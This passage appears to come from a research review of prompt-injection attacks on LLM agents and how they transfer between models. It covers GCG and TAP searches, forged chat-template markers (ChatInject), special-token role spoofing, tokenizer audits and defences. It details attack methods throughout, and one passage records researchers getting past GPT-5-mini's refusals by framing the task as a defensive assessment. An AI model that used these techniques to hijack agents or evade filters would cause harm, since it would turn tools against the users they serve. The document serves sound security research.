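GLM-4 offers the cleanest comparison because all three rows use the same weights. Its rates for optimized strings were similar in every format, so a native call is no harder to produce when the attacker can use the model's gradients. This is consistent with Zou and colleagues, who found a small difference between using GCG to force exact text and using it to elicit compliance.

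But these results come from the source model. ChatGLM had a browser tool, yet the researchers tested only Markdown images on the product. The paper therefore can't show whether native tool calls lose more effectiveness than Markdown images when the attacks transfer. The shared Markdown syntax is a good reason to expect Markdown attacks to work on more products, but this is an inference.

A plain-instruction baseline can also depend heavily on wording. On GLM-4, the plain instruction for the keyword attack never produced a valid image, but the one for the personal-data attack did so 52% of the time. On Mistral Nemo, the keyword instruction came within four points of the best string. A better handwritten prompt might have narrowed the gap on the products too. A garbled string would still have an advantage for this attacker, because a user who reads it before pasting can't tell what it does.

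A shared format also gives developers a simple way to block the attack. Fu and colleagues reported the problem to Mistral on September 9, 2024. Mistral rated it medium severity and four days later stopped LeChat from rendering external images. The researchers confirmed that the fix worked. They contacted ChatGLM's developers on September 18. When the paper came out in October, those developers had only just said they were working on the problem.

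After Mistral's fix, the model could still write the image, but the interface would no longer fetch it, so the fix didn't depend on the model resisting the string. Willison argued in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details* that all chat interfaces should restrict Markdown images this way. Blocking a native browser call has a greater downside, because an assistant that can't open web addresses loses a function its users may want.

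### Transfer between relatives

*Imprompter* reports no test across model families. Fu and colleagues tried the Mistral strings on Mistral's product and the GLM strings on the GLM product. They chose these products because each had a related open-weight model. The high rates therefore don't show that an attacker could develop a string on Mistral Nemo and use it against a model from an unrelated developer.

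A model related to the source model is an easier target because it may share the source model's tokenizer, much of its training data and its training to refuse harmful requests. In the extreme case, the product runs the published weights, so the attacker has optimized directly on the target model without seeing the software around it. LeChat may have been close to this case. Work by Angell and colleagues on model similarity also suggests that related models are easier targets.

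The researchers could have tested the alternative by entering the Mistral string in ChatGLM. Both products rendered Markdown images, so this would have changed the model family without changing the format. A failure would have pointed to the model rather than the syntax, though the products' system prompts would also have differed. Hofer and colleagues later directly compared transfer within and between model families.

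The LeChat result still matters for developers who publish models similar to the ones in their products, because an attacker can run the search on the open version. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may not have this option for closed models with no open counterpart. They thought a search using only a closed model's answers might be feasible, but expected it to be extremely difficult for tool calls this complex.

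## Strings optimized on Qwen3-4B and tried on seven other models

Hofer and colleagues optimized strings on Qwen3-4B, then tested them both within the Qwen family and on other companies' models. Fu and colleagues had tried their strings only on products related to the source models. Hofer and colleagues put the strings inside a tool's output, where a real injection would arrive. On larger Qwen models, the strings kept between about a third and three quarters of their success rate. They almost never worked on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

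### Thirty tokens around a plain request

The experiments ran in AgentDojo's four environments. The researchers picked five user tasks and four attacker goals from each environment. The goals included sending a particular email or deleting a particular file. Pairing every task with every goal gave 20 pairs per environment and 80 in total.

Each injection states the attacker's goal in plain English, with 15 optimized tokens before it and 15 after it. GCG searched for these 30 tokens over 800 steps, trying 256 candidates at each step, or about 205,000 in all. In the office environment, strings with tokens on both sides of the goal succeeded about 14% of the time, compared with 8% when all 30 tokens came before it and 3% when they all came after it.

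The researchers ran every search four times with different random seeds. They tested each resulting injection six times, because an agent's behavior varies between runs.

A single-task string is optimized for one pair, so the attacker has to know what the user will ask the agent to do. A universal string uses the same 30 tokens around any goal. The search for a universal string used 18 training pairs from three of the environments and took about 22 hours on one GPU, compared with 1.5 hours for a single-task string. Across all 80 pairs, single-task strings succeeded on Qwen3-4B 23.0% of the time and universal strings 24.1%.

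### Results on the seven targets

For the transfer test, Hofer and colleagues chose 20 pairs on which a string had worked against Qwen3-4B. They ran the same injections on seven other models without further optimization. The last two columns below show each target's rate divided by the rate on Qwen3-4B.

| Model | Single-task success | Universal success | Single-task retention | Universal retention |
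|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% | 40% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% | 40% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking variant | 21.7% | 22.3% | 35% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3% | 16% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% each | below 2% each | below 4% | below 5% |

Single-task strings were 14 points better than universal ones on the source model but 11 points worse on Qwen3-32B. This looks like the overfitting that Zou and colleagues saw in long searches for jailbreak suffixes. Universal strings were optimized over 18 situations, so they are less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. They also transferred better to other models, although the search didn't select for that.

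However, the universal results rest on only four strings, one from each search. If the researchers ran all four on every pair six times, they made 480 attempts on each target, and the 7.7% on Gemini is about 37 successes. A single unusually good string could account for most of them, but the paper doesn't break the results down by string.

GCG optimized the strings to make a reply open with an announcement of the attacker's action. The thinking variant of Qwen3-235B writes out its reasoning before it acts, which makes that opening hard to produce. The strings still succeeded in more than a fifth of runs, so their effect doesn't seem to depend on the announcement coming first.

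The choice of pairs explains why the source rate is 61.3% here and only 23.0% over all 80 pairs. It may also make retention look slightly too low, because it can inflate the source rate. For example, strings with a true success rate of 20% have an average observed rate of 27% if only those that work at least once in six runs are counted. The bias is negligible for strings that work most of the time, so it probably doesn't change the overall result. An attacker would make a similar selection anyway, by trying strings on a private copy of Qwen3-4B and discarding the failures.

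### What the choice of target sentence rules out

The researchers optimized the strings to make a model write an English sentence announcing the action, not a tool call in Qwen's JSON format. This largely rules out the possibility that the strings failed on other model families because other companies' software wouldn't recognize that format.

They chose this target after comparing it with the literal JSON call on Qwen3-4B. On a reduced set of tasks, strings aimed at the sentence succeeded about 13% of the time and strings aimed at the JSON call about 5%. At least one of four attempts worked for about 35% of pairs with the sentence target and about 30% with the JSON target. The JSON target therefore produced working strings for almost as many pairs, but those strings worked less reliably.

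When the target was a sentence announcing the action, a model from another family could have written that sentence and then made the call in its own syntax. But GPT-5 and Claude rarely carried out the action.

The strings could still depend on Qwen's input format, even though their target sentences are ordinary English. GCG scored every candidate inside Qwen's chat template, with its role markers around the tool output, and used Qwen's tokenizer to split the text.

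The results within the Qwen family can't show whether the strings transfer to models outside it. Models in one family normally share a tokenizer, a chat template and much of their training data, so Qwen3-32B differs from Qwen3-4B mainly in size, while GPT-5 differs from it in all four respects.

The researchers could have isolated the effect of the format by running the same strings on Qwen3-4B under a different template, such as one that gives tool results their own role. They would also have had to check that the model could still do its ordinary tasks, since an unfamiliar template can damage tool use even without an attack. Neither the paper nor its appendix includes such a test.

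A second confound is that the three Qwen targets are all open models, while the four from other families are all commercial models from large American companies. Hofer and colleagues argue that architecture and training, not just size, are the main barrier to transfer, because the strings still worked on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. This is good evidence that size isn't the whole explanation, but the commercial models may resist injections better whichever model the strings were optimized on.

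Testing the strings on an open model from another developer would have helped to separate the two explanations. The researchers attacked one such model, Google's Gemma3-4B, directly with GCG, but didn't include it as a target in the transfer test.

### How much the plain request contributes

Every injection contains the attacker's goal in readable English, so a model may follow it even without the optimized tokens. The paper gives a plain-instruction baseline for Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B and GPT-5, but not for the other six targets in the transfer test.

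This matters most for the larger Qwen models. On Qwen3-4B, the plain request succeeds about 11% of the time, averaged across the four environments. The rate would probably be higher on the 20 pairs in the transfer test, because the researchers chose pairs on which attacks had already succeeded. Larger models may also be better at completing a planted request once they start following it. Much of the 24.7% on Qwen3-32B could therefore come from the plain sentence in the middle of the string.

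Comparing the two kinds of string gives some indirect evidence about the effect of the optimized text. Both contain the same plain goals, so if both tests used the same 20 pairs, the 11-point gap on Qwen3-32B must come from the tokens around the goal. Either the universal tokens help on that model or the single-task tokens hurt. The same reasoning applies to the six-point gap on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the optimized text may have had a small effect there too.

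The missing comparison matters less for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The plain request combined with the optimized tokens succeeded less than 2% of the time, so the attacker gained very little against these two models from the search on Qwen.

### TAP, a search that needs only the model's answers

Hofer and colleagues also tried a black-box method, tree of attacks with pruning (TAP), which Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, had introduced for jailbreaking chatbots. TAP uses one language model as an attacker and another as an evaluator. In each round:

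1. The attacker writes several variations of each current prompt.
2. The evaluator discards those that seem unlikely to work.
3. The target model answers the rest, and the evaluator scores its answers.
4. If none has succeeded, the highest-scoring prompts become the starting points for the next round.

Mehrotra and colleagues reported jailbreaking GPT-4 on 90% of requests, using about 29 queries per request. Success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48% when the attacker wrote only one variation per round instead of several. Their prompts transferred to other models about as well as those from earlier methods.

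For agents, Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 as the attacker and GPT-5-mini as the evaluator. The attacker received the agent's reply and any tool calls, then revised the injection. The search ran for up to five rounds and kept at most eight candidates per round. The researchers left out the check that discards off-topic prompts before they reach the target, because it didn't help.

| Method | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 | How it reached GPT-5 |
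|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, single-task | 23.0% | below 1% | Transfer from open models |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | below 1% | Transfer from open models |
| TAP, single-task | 44.6% | 4.5% | Search on GPT-5 itself |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% | Search on GPT-5 itself |

TAP did almost twice as well as GCG on Qwen3-4B, although it had no access to the model's weights, and a single-task search took about 0.6 hours instead of 1.5. The GPT-5 figures for TAP don't measure transfer, because the search tested its candidates on GPT-5 directly. Even so, TAP succeeded less than 5% of the time on GPT-5, so the failure of the Qwen strings there can't be due only to their having been optimized on a different model.

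An attacker who tries repeatedly can succeed on many tasks even when the average success rate is low. With four separate attempts on GPT-5, universal TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs. Single-task TAP had almost the same average success rate but succeeded at least once on about 14% of pairs, because its successes were concentrated on fewer of them.

The results also depend on the attacker model's capability. With GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5 as the attacker, universal TAP fell from 45.2% to 10.7% on Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% on GPT-5. Single-task TAP fell less, from 44.6% to 36.6% on Qwen3-4B. A more capable attacker might therefore exceed the published rates, particularly with universal injections. A better evaluator might help too, since only 52.3% of the attacks that GPT-5-mini judged successful on Qwen3-4B had worked.

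The attacker model's safety training was another obstacle. GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write an injection, and in some of those it did write, it warned the target that the text was malicious. After the researchers presented the task as a defensive security assessment and penalized refusals, the share of empty injections fell from 37% to 2%.

### Different wording for different models

Hofer and colleagues do not report testing TAP injections on models other than the ones they were built on, so it is unclear whether these readable injections transfer better than garbled ones. Their examples suggest that many injections built on Qwen3-4B would fail on GPT-5.

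A generic claim of authority, such as a fake system override, often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders and continued with the user's task. The injections that worked on GPT-5 fit into that task. One looked like a bill with payment instructions. Another claimed the calendar would stay locked until the agent deleted a certain file, which made the deletion seem necessary to do what the user wanted.

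GPT-5 also tended to ask for more details before acting, even when the injection told it not to. Asking first stops an attack that relies on the agent acting without the user's input, and is unrelated to tokenizers or tool-call syntax.

These differences suggest that a shared format wouldn't remove every barrier to transfer, because the models respond to different kinds of persuasion. Injections built on GPT-5 might still work on Qwen3-4B, since a plausible bill could fool both models, but the researchers didn't test transfer in that direction.

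### Random changes did about as well as gradients

GCG uses gradients to identify promising token swaps, which is supposed to be its main advantage. To test this, Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient-based proposals with random ones and left the rest of the search unchanged. On Slack and office tasks with Qwen3-4B, attacks succeeded about 33% of the time with random proposals and about 25% with gradient-based ones. With four attempts per pair, at least one worked on 67% of pairs with random proposals and 50% with gradient-based ones.

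Gradients clearly didn't help the search much in this test. The researchers suggest that the effect of swapping a token is too irregular for a local gradient to predict. The test covered only one small model and two environments, so it doesn't establish that random proposals are better than gradient-guided ones.

This result is relevant to one of the limits they acknowledge, which is that they tested transfer from only one source model. They note that optimizing over several models at once could improve transfer across families. However, GCG needs the models to share a tokenizer, which would rule out most combinations of families.

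A search with random proposals, such as the RAILS method that Nurlanov and colleagues used for jailbreaks, doesn't have this problem. An attacker could use the same idea to optimize strings for tool calls on, say, Qwen and Gemma together. The 2% rates are for strings optimized on one small model, and strings from a joint search might succeed more often.

Qwen3-4B may also be a poor source because it was the most vulnerable of the three models in the main experiment. Strings that have to overcome more resistance may transfer better, as Ball and colleagues saw with jailbreak suffixes.

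### Later tests with other source models

Several studies from 2026 report much higher transfer across model families than Hofer and colleagues found. In these studies, the attacker supplies the tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The attacker can then write a tool's description as well as plant text in data, so the two kinds of attack aren't directly comparable.

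*SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a malicious tool that claims to repair corrupted text. The attacker also plants optimized text in data that the agent will read. This text is meant to make the agent begin its reasoning by mentioning a decoding error, so that calling the repair tool seems like the sensible next step. In a second version, the tool claims to resolve contradictions, and the optimized text is in the tool's description.

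The researchers built the triggers with a search based on GCG, using either Qwen 2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B as the source model. The table shows how often triggers from the Qwen model led each target model to call the malicious tool.

| Target | Repair tool, trigger in data | Contradiction tool, trigger in description |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (source) | 75.0% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 67.3% |
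| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.5% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 32.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.2% | 25.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 59.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 84.6% | 15.4% |

Whether a model belonged to the Qwen family made no consistent difference in these tests. The repair trigger worked better on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than on Qwen 2.5 72B, and Qwen3-Max had both the highest and the lowest rates in the table. Zhou and colleagues also report that the repair triggers remained effective on the newer GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

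Part of this success probably comes from the readable tool description, which is carried over with the trigger. The transfer table has no baseline for the same kind of tool with an unoptimized trigger, but the paper's main results include one for the two source models. Summed across scenarios, the unoptimized version worked in 4 of 52 cases on Qwen 2.5 7B and 38 of 52 (73%) on Llama 3.1 8B. The optimized trigger from Qwen worked in only 63.5% of cases on Llama, so the high transfer rate there is no evidence that the optimized tokens helped.

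The evidence of real transfer is better for Qwen 2.5 72B. In a separate test with a 20-round task, the plain version had limited success on that model in the early rounds and almost none later. The optimized trigger's contribution on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remains uncertain.

The attack is also easier than those in AgentDojo, for two reasons. Repairing an error appears to help with the user's task, whereas most AgentDojo goals compete with it. And the attacker only needs the model to call the malicious tool, which can do its harm whatever arguments the model passes.

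Zhou and colleagues found that repair triggers transferred better from Qwen to Llama than from Llama to Qwen. Qwen was the more resistant of the two. Ball and colleagues also saw better transfer from the more resistant model, which in their experiment was Llama. This pattern suggests that an attacker should choose a source model that is difficult to attack.

Using a literal tool call as the optimization target doesn't completely prevent transfer either. In *Breaking MCP with Function Hijacking Attacks*, Belkhiter, Zizzo and colleagues (2026) added GCG tokens to a function's description to make models choose that function regardless of the user's request. They optimized the tokens to make the model output the function's name, preceded for some models by the model's special token for opening a tool call. The attack succeeded 62.5% to 81.9% of the time on new requests to the source models, and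 11.2% to 27.6% of the time on models of other sizes and families.

These rates are well above those for GPT-5 and Claude in the AgentDojo test, even though the target contained model-specific syntax. But this task is much smaller than getting a model to send a specified email during other work. In this benchmark, the model chooses from only two to four functions, and the attack aims only to get the right function name, leaving the model to fill in the arguments.

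*A2M* (2026) measures separately whether the model calls the malicious tool and whether the attacker gets the intended result. It optimized tool descriptions and outputs on GLM-4.6, then tested them unchanged on four other models. The average rate of calls to the malicious tool fell from 93.6% to 63.6%, about two thirds of its original level. The average attack success rate fell from 74.4% to 24.5%, about one third of its original level. Counting only tool calls would have made the attack look twice as transferable. The agent software stayed the same, so a change of framework can't explain the drop.

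Attacks can transfer poorly even between frontier models in the same family. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to write injections against GPT-5.6-Terra, then tested it without further training on GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in that family. The attacker model wrote new injections for Sol, so this result measures how well the attacker transfers, not the injections themselves. With ten attempts per case, it succeeded 45.0% of the time on Terra and 7.3% on Sol, a retention of 16%, which is about the same as the universal Qwen strings achieved on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

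## ChatInject and forged chat templates

When strings built on Qwen3-4B failed on GPT-5 and Claude, the weights, tokenizer and chat template had all changed. ChatInject, an attack that Chang and colleagues first described in September 2025, allows a more direct test of the template. The attacker sends one model the same malicious request several times and changes only the role markers around it.

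### A wrapper copied from a template

ChatInject adds forged chat-template markers to an ordinary injection, which consists of an emphatic order to disregard earlier instructions followed by a request. The attacker copies a model's published chat template, putting the order between imitation system markers and the request between imitation user markers. This involves no optimization, and the injection's wording stays the same. The text arrives inside a tool's output, which has the lowest level of authority. If the forgery works, the model treats the tool's output as finished and the attacker's text as a new message from someone with more authority.

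In tests by Chang and colleagues on six open models, forging each model's chat template raised the average attack success rate from 15.1% to 45.9% on InjecAgent and from 5.2% to 32.1% on AgentDojo. The forged templates also distracted the models from the user's request. The large Qwen3 model completed 80.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with no attack, 50.9% with a plain injection and 28.3% with a forged one.

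Attackers can also use forged markers to fake a whole conversation. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write seven-turn dialogues in which an assistant gradually agrees to do what the attacker wants. Averaged over models and benchmarks, these dialogues succeeded 13.8% of the time with plain speaker labels and 45.6% with forged markers. A single request with forged markers succeeded 39.0% of the time, so most of the gain came from the markers rather than the persuasion.

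Grok-2 was an exception. Forging its own template left the success rate on InjecAgent almost unchanged, at about 17%. The researchers suggest this is because Grok-2's template separates roles with only a light divider, so imitating it adds little authority to an injected message.

### The right template and the wrong one

The table shows success rates for four of the targets. For each one, it includes the foreign templates that did best and worst.

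| Target | Plain text | Own template | Best foreign template | Worst foreign template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **InjecAgent** | | | | |
| Qwen3 | 8.6% | 39.4% | 35.8% (Kimi-K2) | 3.0% (GPT-oss) |
| Llama 4 | 50.1% | 79.3% | 40.5% (Gemma 3) | 14.0% (GLM-4.5) |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.2% | 0.3% (GPT-oss) | 0.0% (Kimi-K2) |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.6% | 67.3% | 53.7% (Qwen3) | 9.7% (GLM-4.5) |
| **AgentDojo** | | | | |
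| Qwen3 | 17.5% | 54.8% | 47.0% (Kimi-K2) | 15.4% (GLM-4.5) |
| Llama 4 | 1.0% | 19.0% | 11.6% (Qwen3) | 3.9% (GLM-4.5) |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | 3.3% (Llama 4) | 0.5% (Grok-2) |
| Kimi-K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | 15.5% (Qwen3) | 3.1% (Grok-2) |

On InjecAgent, an injection in the wrong model's template can succeed less often than one with no template. Llama 4 followed half of the injected requests that had no template, but only 14.0% of those in GLM-4.5's template. GLM-4.5 followed more than half of the requests in its own template and almost none in any other.

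Foreign templates did better on AgentDojo than on InjecAgent. Across all pairings of an open model with a foreign template, the wrapper beat plain text in 25 of 34 cases on AgentDojo and 12 of 35 on InjecAgent, where most of the gains were less than a percentage point. This is partly because Llama 4's plain-text rate was high on InjecAgent, where a bad wrapper could lower it a lot, and low on AgentDojo, where almost any change could raise it. That doesn't explain the results for Qwen3. GPT-oss's template lowered Qwen3's rate from 8.6% to 3.0% on InjecAgent but raised it from 17.5% to 36.0% on AgentDojo.

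The weights and the request stay the same when the template changes, so any difference in an injection's effect comes from format alone. With Kimi-K2's template in place of Qwen3's own, injections against Qwen3 retain 91% of their effect on InjecAgent and 86% on AgentDojo. With GPT-oss's template, they retain 8% and 66%. Changing the markers can therefore remove nearly all of an injection's effect or very little of it, depending on the template and the benchmark.

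### Similarity between templates

Chang and colleagues tested whether a forged template works better the more it resembles the target's own. They joined each template's role markers into one string, ran the strings through a smaller model M from the target's family, and compared the resulting vectors:

```
E_M(T)           = average of M's last-layer vectors over the tokens of T, scaled to length 1
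similarity(T, T′) = E_M(T) · E_M(T′)
```

Here T is the target's own template and T′ is the forged one. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The measure depends on how the model processes the markers, so the same two templates can be more similar for one model than for another.

On AgentDojo, success rose with similarity for all three targets analysed (Qwen3, GPT-oss and Llama 4), although the effect was weak for GPT-oss. The ranking for Qwen3, from most to least similar, was Kimi-K2 (47.0% success), GPT-oss (36.0%), Llama 4 (27.3%), GLM-4.5 (15.4%) and Grok-2 (19.2%). Only the last two success rates are out of order.

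The same ranking is much less useful on InjecAgent. Kimi-K2's template succeeded 35.8% of the time there, and the other four succeeded between 3.0% and 4.1% of the time. Ranking by similarity identified the one template that worked but didn't help distinguish among the rest. With so few templates and targets, it's also hard to separate the effect of similarity from that of other differences, such as how clearly each template marks a change of speaker.

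The researchers also rewrote the templates in look-alike Unicode characters, which a person would barely notice but which produce different tokens. The attack's success rate on AgentDojo dropped from 54.8% to 17.5% on Qwen3 and from 51.4% to 0.3% on GPT-oss, the same rates as for plain text. By the researchers' measure, these versions were less similar to the original than any foreign template.

An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses can't pick the matching template, but combining several templates in one injection gave steadier results than choosing one at random.

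### Closed models and their open relatives

The developers of GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro don't publish the models' chat templates, so Chang and colleagues attacked these three models with templates from open models. Each of the three has a related open model from the same developer.

| Target | Plain text | Relative's template | Qwen3's template | Best template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **InjecAgent** | | | | |
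| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 23.6% (GPT-oss) | 31.7% | Qwen3 |
| Grok-3 | 2.3% | 19.7% (Grok-2) | 29.8% | Gemma 3, 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4% | 20.2% (Gemma 3) | 27.4% | Qwen3 |
| **AgentDojo** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 6.4% | 40.1% (GPT-oss) | 27.3% | GPT-oss |
| Grok-3 | 8.2% | 37.0% (Grok-2) | 33.2% | Grok-2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.2% | 10.3% (Gemma 3) | 10.1% | Gemma 3 |

The attack clearly transfers to closed models. The researchers also infer that many closed models use templates much like those of their open relatives, but the evidence is mixed. On AgentDojo, the open relative's template worked best on all three models, although Gemini's result was a virtual tie. On InjecAgent, it didn't work best on any of them. Grok-3 was most vulnerable to Gemma's template, at 50.9%, and xAI is unlikely to have built Grok-3 around Google's markers.

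Another explanation is that models learn to recognize common template styles from their training data, whichever template they use themselves. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) notes that many language models use markers like Qwen's. Those markers probably appear often in code and documentation on the web, which would explain why Qwen3's template beat plain text on all three closed models on both benchmarks.

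In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) attacked GPT, Gemini and commercial Qwen models on AgentDojo using chat templates from related open models. Averaged over eight models, including one open model from DeepSeek, these attacks succeeded 54.1% of the time, compared with 39.9% for a request placed between ordinary information tags. This supports the claim that a related model's template works, but Deng and colleagues didn't compare it with an unrelated model's template, so the result can't show that the relationship matters.

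In the same study, Deng and colleagues reran ChatInject's multi-turn version with their own wording to make the comparison fair. It averaged 38.5%, slightly below the simple tags. ChatInject's advantage therefore seems to depend on the wording and the models as well as on the markers.

### Forged turns on the models of 2026

Edelman and colleagues found that newer closed models also accept forged messages. Their injections make it look as if the tool result has ended, the model has replied and the user has made a new request. To account for requests that a model would refuse from anyone, they also had the real user make the same requests. In AgentDojo's office environment, GPT-5.4 carried out the attacker's task 47.8% of the time when the request was forged and 49.8% when it came from the real user. The rates for Claude Opus 5 were 29.7% and 28.6%, and those for the older Claude Opus 4.8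 were 22.0% and 34.8%.

These rates are far higher than those Hofer and colleagues found for Qwen-built strings on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the tests aren't equivalent. Edelman and colleagues turned off AgentDojo's usual escaping of tool output, which rewrites certain characters so that they count as plain content. They also wrote the forged requests to sound like a user, so the rates don't show how much the markers contribute on their own.

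The agent framework's format for tool results also affected the attack. When the researchers restored AgentDojo's default YAML format, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4, at 87% of the rate for genuine requests, but not on Opus 5. When they switched to JSON and escaped quotation marks and line breaks, the attack succeeded at more than 80% of the genuine rate on both models. Testing a model with one output format can therefore give the wrong impression of its resistance with another.

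### What a special token adds

A role marker can reach the model as a single special token or as several ordinary ones. The tokenizer's vocabulary reserves the special tokens for these markers, and in training they appear only at real boundaries between messages. If the same characters turn up in an email, the tokenizer can convert them into the special token or split them like any other text. Qwen's marker for the start of a message, for example, becomes either one special token or six ordinary ones, though the characters look the same in a log either way.

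Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, used this to separate the effect of the special token from that of the text. They ran the same forged injections on InjecAgent (which is from a different group, also with a first author named Zhan), once with the markers as special tokens and once with them split into ordinary tokens. Splitting the markers makes the input longer, so in the special-token condition they split some ordinary words to add the same number of tokens. The table shows success rates for the direct-harm attacks.

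| Model | Markers as special tokens | Same markers as ordinary tokens | Plain labels such as "System:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

On three of the four models, most of the attack's success depended on the special tokens. This may explain why foreign templates did so badly on InjecAgent. A foreign marker usually has no special token in the target's vocabulary, so the target processes it as ordinary text. On Llama 3.1 and Seed-OSS, even the model's own markers did worse than plain labels when processed as ordinary text. The attack on GLM-4.5 needed that model's own special tokens in this test, and nearly every foreign template failed against it in the ChatInject tests.

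Qwen3-8B could recognize its markers from their spelling, but it relied on reasoning to do so. When the researchers prevented it from writing out its reasoning, the attack's success rate with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the rate with special tokens rose slightly. Capitalizing the first letter of the marker also lowered the attack's success rate by 39 percentage points, so the model was recognizing a particular spelling rather than anything that looked like a tag.

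Deng and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that tag-like syntax mattered more than special tokens. When they split Qwen3-8B's markers into single characters, the probability of the attacker's tool call dropped only from 100.00% to 99.99%. But they had chosen cases in which the attack already worked, and the probability was already at its maximum. When Zhan, Song and colleagues split the markers in the same way and counted successful attacks, the success rate fell by 54 percentage points.

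The extra authority seems to come from training. In three pairs of models, when the marker was a special token, the version trained to follow instructions preferred the attacker's tool more strongly than the version without that training. On Llama 3.1, replacing the marker's input vector with that of a different special token left the attack's success rate almost as high, at 96.1%. Replacing it with the average vector of the ordinary pieces reduced the rate to 58.4%.

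The effect was smaller in complete agent tasks. On AgentDojo, special tokens added 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B.

How much special tokens help an attack also depends on what else protects the model. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) put injections into text that five open models had to classify or answer questions about. When the system message was a simple task description, a forged user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time with special tokens and 92.8% without them. The plain injection already succeeded 62.5% of the time, so there was little room for a difference.

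The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the plain injection's success rate to 4.1%, but the forged turn still succeeded 98.3% of the time with special tokens and 50.0% without them. An agent that has learned to distrust tool output is more like the model with this added sentence. However, the test counted an attack as successful if a certain string appeared in the answer, and didn't require a tool call.

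### Sounding like the user

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models identify the speaker mainly from the style of the text, and less from role markers. To test this, they trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, on a model's internal activations. The training data was the same web text placed inside different role markers, so the probe could learn only how the markers affect the activations.

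They then applied the probe to a conversation that included gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. On average, the probe gave the reasoning an 85% probability of being the model's own thoughts. This average was 83% without any markers and 85% when the researchers marked the entire conversation as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most.

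If style is enough, an injection doesn't need to match the target's template, which may also be why fake delimiters that human attackers invent can work. Imitating a user should transfer well because users write in similar ways to every model, but imitating a model's reasoning may not, because models reason in different styles. Ye and colleagues copied the target's style when they forged reasoning, and the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10% when they rewrote the same argument in neutral language.

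The text was identical in both conditions, so style can't explain the difference between special and ordinary tokens. Models seem to use both style and special tokens as evidence, in different proportions. Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a given snippet came from a tool, sometimes with misleading content and sometimes with fake markers around random text. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake markers did. GPT-5.4 was more easily fooled by content. An injection that combines the two is therefore likely to transfer to more models than one that uses only one of them.

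### Keeping special tokens out of tool output

Anyone who runs an open model controls its tokenizer and can prevent text in a tool result from becoming a special token. Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option for this, but it covers only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Yang and colleagues examined the tokenizers of 256 widely downloaded chat models. With default settings, an attacker could forge at least one marker as a real special token on all 256, and 56.6% were still vulnerable with the option on.

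The gaps mostly involve the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning, which matter most for agents. They also vary by developer. With the option on, 84.7% of the Qwen tokenizers in the audit were still open to forgery, while none from Meta, Google or OpenAI were. Zhan, Song and colleagues confirmed that the remaining markers are useful to an attacker. Injections built only from these markers did 9.4 to 19.9 points better when the markers were encoded as reserved tokens than when they were encoded as ordinary tokens.

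Yang and colleagues propose removing the link between a marker's spelling and its special token. The software inserts the special tokens for real messages directly, and the tokenizer that handles message content cannot produce them. This reduced the success rate of forged tool results from 33.1% to 7.4%, averaged over the two tested models that had a tool role. But the success rate of forged system messages rose from 46.9% to 68.0%, because the text stayed in the user's message and the model was more likely to follow it there.

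These fixes remove the special token but leave the text, so they can't protect a model that recognises markers by their spelling. An attacker can also search for markers the defence doesn't cover. When Zhan, Song and colleagues did this, the best came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended success rate.

### Filters, reminders and detectors

Filters delete or alter anything in tool output that looks like a role marker. *Separator Injection Attack* (2025) found that on Mistral-7B, filtering special tokens reduced the effectiveness of forged-marker attacks to about that of ordinary injections. But Chang and colleagues found that slightly altered markers can get past simple filters and still work better than plain-text injections.

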